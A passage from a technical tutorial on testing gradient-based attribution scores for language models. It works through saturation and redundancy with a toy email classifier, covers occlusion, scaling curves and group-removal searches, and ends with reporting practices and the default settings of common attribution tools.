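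### Repeated information and unusual text

Removal tests have the same problem with redundancy as occlusion. If a prompt states a fact three times and a method correctly ranks two of the statements at the top, removing those two may have no effect. The test then counts both scores as errors until it also removes the third statement, which may never happen if it removes only a few tokens. Removal tests are therefore least reliable for the redundant inputs that gradients are most likely to miss.

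Removal tests also give the model text unlike its training data. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, note that models like BERT usually train with only 12–15% of tokens masked, while removal tests can mask up to 100%. The output may then change because the text is strange, whichever tokens are missing. A high comprehensiveness score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness without a random comparison. Basu and Chakraborty applied the same idea to reasoning steps instead of tokens. The standard comprehensiveness score disagreed with their win rate, which compares against random steps, in 44% of 120 cases. In 92% of those disagreements, the standard score was favourable and the win rate was not.

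Madsen and colleagues address the problem by fine-tuning the model with half of each training batch intact and a random share of the tokens masked in the other half, so the model learns to handle text with any amount missing. They also recompute the scores after each round of masking, because a word can become more important once its duplicate is gone. In tests on 16 datasets, occlusion-based methods were generally more faithful than gradient methods, although some gradient methods also improved.

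Occlusion has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the same operation as the test. The training also produces a different model, so it can't show whether explanations of an existing model are faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* builds masking into training from the start. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens, so masking a token doesn't make the text unusual for the model. However, the output may still not change if the same fact appears elsewhere in the prompt.

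## How can you tell a saturated input from an irrelevant one?

A token with a gradient score near zero may be irrelevant, saturated, or redundant with another token. To tell these cases apart, we have to run the model on other inputs.

For example, suppose a company's email classifier reads four words: "the", "refund", "broken" and "faulty". Each word has one input cell, which is 1 in the email and 0 in the reference input. The logit for a refund request is

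$$S = 0.01\,x_{\text{the}} + 4\,\sigma(20\,x_{\text{refund}} - 10)\,\min(1,\; x_{\text{broken}} + x_{\text{faulty}})$$

"Refund" opens a gate, and either "broken" or "faulty" supplies enough evidence of a defect. "The" has almost no effect. The logit is 4.01 with all four words and 0 with none. Gradient-times-input gives "the" 0.01, "refund" 0.0036, and "broken" and "faulty" zero, so the least important word gets the highest score.

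### Choose the target score

The first step is to check that the target is a logit or a difference between two logits. If the target was a probability, the heatmap needs to be recomputed, because a confident prediction shrinks every score.

If the scores become large when they are computed from the logit instead of the probability, the softmax or sigmoid at the output was shrinking them. If they stay small compared with the logit, either the function is flat somewhere deeper in the network or the tokens don't matter. In the example, where the probability is 0.982, switching to the logit makes all the scores 57 times larger. But "refund" still scores only 0.0036, compared with a logit of 4.01, so the output function isn't the main problem.

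### Compare the scores with the true change

Next, run the model once on the reference input and compute the completeness gap:

$$\text{gap} = \big[S(x) - S(x')\big] - \sum_{t,i} (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i})\, g_{t,i}$$

The true change in the example is 4.01 and the scores add up to 0.014, so they account for only 0.3% of it.

A large gap means the function is nonlinear somewhere between the reference and the input. Saturation can cause this, but so can thresholds, products and normalisation layers. If the true change is close to zero, the reference may be on the same plateau as the input, so another reference is worth trying.

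A small gap is less informative because errors can cancel. Consider

$$S = \max(0,\; x - 10) + \min(10,\; y)$$

at $x = 15$ and $y = 20$, with a reference of zero. The output is 15, of which $x$ contributes 5 and $y$ contributes 10. Gradient-times-input gives $x$ a score of 15 and $y$ a score of 0. These add up to exactly 15, so the gap is zero even though both scores are wrong by 10.

For integrated gradients, the gap measures only numerical error, because the exact scores always sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the completeness check trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by design.

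### Scale from the reference to the input

The third step is to plot the target score at evenly spaced points between the reference and the input:

$$S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Ten or twenty points are usually enough for a first look, and each needs only a forward pass. We can scale the whole prompt, or scale one token and leave the others unchanged. The table shows the logit for both curves.

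| What we scale | $\alpha = 0$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole email | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 3.53 | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| "refund" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 3.53 | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| "the" | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| "broken" | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| "broken" and "faulty" | 0.01 | 1.61 | 3.21 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 |

The curve for the whole email rises and then flattens, which shows saturation but not which words cause it. The curve for "refund" has the same shape, so that word is on a plateau. A straight rising line would have meant the word's gradient score was about right, and a peak at $\alpha = 1$ would have meant the slope was zero only at that point.

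A flat curve shows only that the output doesn't change along that path. "Broken" looks even less important than "the", but the last row shows that it matters when "faulty" changes with it. The curve for a whole prompt can also be flat even when an input matters. For $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs at 1 and a reference of zero, the output stays at 0 along the whole path because the inputs cancel, but removing $x_2$ alone raises the output to 1.

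Normalisation can make the curve misleading too. In BLOOM, for example, shrinking a word embedding has almost no effect until the embedding is tiny. So with a zero reference, any word that matters produces a curve that jumps near $\alpha = 0$ and then stays flat, even if no unit has saturated. Using another word's embedding as the reference avoids this.

### Remove low-scoring tokens one at a time

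The left end of a single-token curve shows the output with that token occluded. For a long prompt, it therefore saves time to occlude the low-scoring tokens first and draw full curves only for those whose occlusion changes the output.

In the example, removing "refund" lowers the logit by 4.00, removing "the" lowers it by 0.01, and removing "broken" or "faulty" alone changes nothing. These effects add up to the total change of 4.01, so a reader could wrongly conclude that "broken" and "faulty" don't matter.

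A disagreement between occlusion and the gradient is informative only if both use the same target and the same reference. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking the target, the reference, the size of the tokens or words being scored, and any numerical error before concluding that two methods really disagree.

Agreement between gradient-times-input and occlusion doesn't settle whether an input is saturated or irrelevant either. Both methods give "broken" and "faulty" a score of zero here, even though Bau Lab's course notes suggest that agreement among methods should increase confidence. The same notes say that attribution underestimates tokens that matter only together.

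The replacement for a removed token should be as ordinary as possible. In their Captum paper, Miglani and colleagues suggest replacing a city with another city, which keeps the sentence natural but measures only the effect of that particular city.

It also helps to repeat the test with a second replacement. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeated a whole benchmark with padding tokens instead of zeros, keeping the length and positions the same. The paper's own methods had the best or joint-best average in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. A single token's effect can be less stable than an average over a benchmark, so an effect that appears with only one replacement needs more testing.

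### Remove tokens in groups

If several tokens together have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, they are redundant. But there are too many groups to test them all. A hundred tokens form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five.

A simple search needs at most about one run per token:

1. Leave any token with a large effect of its own in the prompt.
2. Remove all the other tokens together.
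3. If the output changes much more than the single effects would suggest, put the tokens back one at a time. If the large change persists without a token's removal, leave that token in. Otherwise, remove it again.
4. Compare the final group with random groups of the same size.

In the example, removing "the", "broken" and "faulty" together lowers the logit by 4.01, although their separate effects add up to only 0.01. After we put "the" back, the drop is still 4.00, so we leave "the" in the input. Putting either of the other words back restores the logit, so the final group is "broken" and "faulty".

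The first step matters because a decisive token can hide redundancy. Removing "refund", "broken" and "faulty" together lowers the logit by 4.00, the same as removing "refund" alone. The search finds only one group at a time, and removing many tokens at once may damage the text. The comparison in step 4 reduces this risk because the final group is usually much smaller.

Sometimes the content suggests which inputs to group. Miglani and colleagues give the examples of a city and its state, or a name and its pronoun, which Captum can mask as one unit. For documents, we can look for repeated facts. *One Fact, Many Places* found that 19.5% of the questions in its main test sample had an exact copy of a required fact outside the region labelled as the source. Automatically finding and masking copies closed 78% of the gap between masking one region and masking every known copy. Simply masking every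 occurrence of a key string changed at least as many answers, but it masked three times the area.

With random masks, we can find groups that nobody would guess. Suppose we keep "refund" and remove each other word with probability $p$. Removing "broken" matters only if we also remove "faulty", so the average drop is about $4p$ higher when "broken" is missing than when it is present. This difference is 2 with $p = 0.5$, but only 0.2 with $p = 0.05$. Redundancy is therefore easy to miss with small masks, but large masks may make the text meaningless.

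*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses random masks to look for interactions in language models. It trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's output from which parts of the input are present, then extracts the important interactions from the trees. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 model runs for 100 features, and ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. Treating sentences rather than words as features reduces the number of runs further, but can't separate redundant words within a sentence.

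ProxySPEX relies on the observation that large groups of interacting features usually contain smaller groups that also matter. In two tasks, this held for more than 80% of the relevant subsets. Redundant words can fit this pattern even if removing one from the full prompt has no effect. When half the words are missing, "faulty" is often among them, and "broken" then matters on its own.

The table combines the results for the example.

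| Word | Gradient-times-input | Curve when scaled alone | Drop when removed alone | Drop in a group | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.01 | Almost flat | 0.01 | Adds 0.01 to any group | Almost irrelevant |
| "refund" | 0.0036 | Rises, then flattens | 4.00 | Not needed | On a plateau |
| "broken" | 0 | Flat | 0 | 4.00 with "faulty" | Redundant |
| "faulty" | 0 | Flat | 0 | 4.00 with "broken" | Redundant |

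Integrated gradients would give the four words 0.01, 3.72, 0.14 and 0.14. These scores correctly add up to the total change in the logit, but the two redundant words together get only 7% of the credit, even though the logit falls to almost zero when both are removed. Along the straight path, the combined effect of "broken" and "faulty" reaches its limit while the gate is only half open, so most of the rise in the logit comes from the gate.

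A joint effect shows that the output depends on the group, but not which member the model used. *One Fact, Many Places* makes this point about copies of a fact. The absence of a joint effect is also inconclusive. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 53% of the paper's test items correctly after every known copy was removed. Some copies may have remained, or the correct answers may have come from training or a guess. Calling a token in a real prompt "irrelevant" therefore means that it had no effect in any of the tests we tried.

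### When the prompt is too long to test every token

Gradient scores can serve as a first filter when there are too many candidates to test directly. *AtP* ranks a model's internal components by attribution patching, then measures the true effects of the top candidates. These measurements reveal components that scored too high, but not important ones that the filter dropped. In the email example, keeping only the top-scoring word would keep "the" and drop the three words that matter.

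Testing a random sample of the low-scoring tokens gives some protection against overlooking ones that matter. If removing 60 of them one at a time has no noticeable effect, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the low-scoring tokens have an effect on their own. In a prompt with 900 such tokens, that could still be about 45 tokens. This test can't detect redundancy between tokens, because that requires removing them in groups.

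The gradient ranking is a poor guide to which low-scoring tokens to sample, so it is better to sample them at random. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the effects of changing tokens in two language models. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. A possible explanation given in the paper is that most scores were small and dominated by noise.

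*AtP* instead repeatedly changes random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, it compares the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't, and uses the difference to put an upper bound on any effect the filter missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up. Redundancy breaks this assumption, so the bound may be wrong in the same cases that removing components one at a time would miss.

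For a single important prediction, occluding every token is often affordable even in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and then no filter is necessary.

### What to report with a heatmap

A heatmap doesn't show which target, reference or reduction produced it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. The table shows the completed checklist for gradient-times-input on the email.

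| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Model and target | Hand-built classifier; logit for a refund request |
| Features and display | One cell per word; signed scores without rescaling |
| Reference | Zero for every word |
| Meaning of absence | Set a word's cell to zero and leave the others unchanged |
| Path or sampling | None; gradient at the actual input only |
| Mathematical properties | Not complete: scores total 0.014 for a change of 4.01 |
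| Approximation and randomness | Exact derivatives; no random sampling |
| Sanity check | None; the weights and answer are known |
| Faithfulness or stability | Removing the top-scoring word lowers the logit by only 0.01 |
| Known failure modes | "Refund" is on a plateau; "broken" and "faulty" are redundant |

The sanity check for a trained network is to replace its weights with random ones and see whether the scores change substantially. A substantial change can show that the scores depend on what the model learned, but not that the low scores are correct.

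The checklist only requires authors to list which failure modes might apply, so an author can list saturation without testing for it. In their own example for integrated gradients, Sarpong and Commey note only that saturation is possible. A useful report would also give the completeness gap, how many low-scoring tokens the author removed alone and in groups, and the largest effect found. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether the author found a low-scoring token to be irrelevant or never tested it.

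Many users never change software defaults. Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* lists the probability of the next token as the default target. Applying the softmax can change both the size and the ranking of attribution scores, although the page justifies the default by claiming that the softmax has no effect on them. A logit-based target is better for checking for saturation. When the user supplies a language model's output text, Captum uses the log-probability of that text, which also flattens when the model is confident.

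Interpreto's *Saliency*, which computes gradient-times-input on logits by default, averages the scores of the tokens in each word. If a word's two tokens score 6 and 0, the word scores 3, so the displayed scores don't add up to the total of the token scores. Computing the completeness gap requires the sum of the signed token scores.

Captum's saliency method returns absolute gradients by default, so its scores can't be compared with the true change. Its Integrated Gradients method defaults to a zero reference and 50 steps, and it reports the completeness gap only on request. Potts's notebook requests the gap and passes it to the heatmap display, which makes numerical errors easier to notice.

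Potts's test function, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, is also a quick way to check what a general-purpose tool computes. At $x = 2$ with a reference of zero, integrated gradients should return 1. At $x = 0$, a saliency score of 1 means the tool returned the plain gradient, and a score of 0 means it multiplied the gradient by the input.
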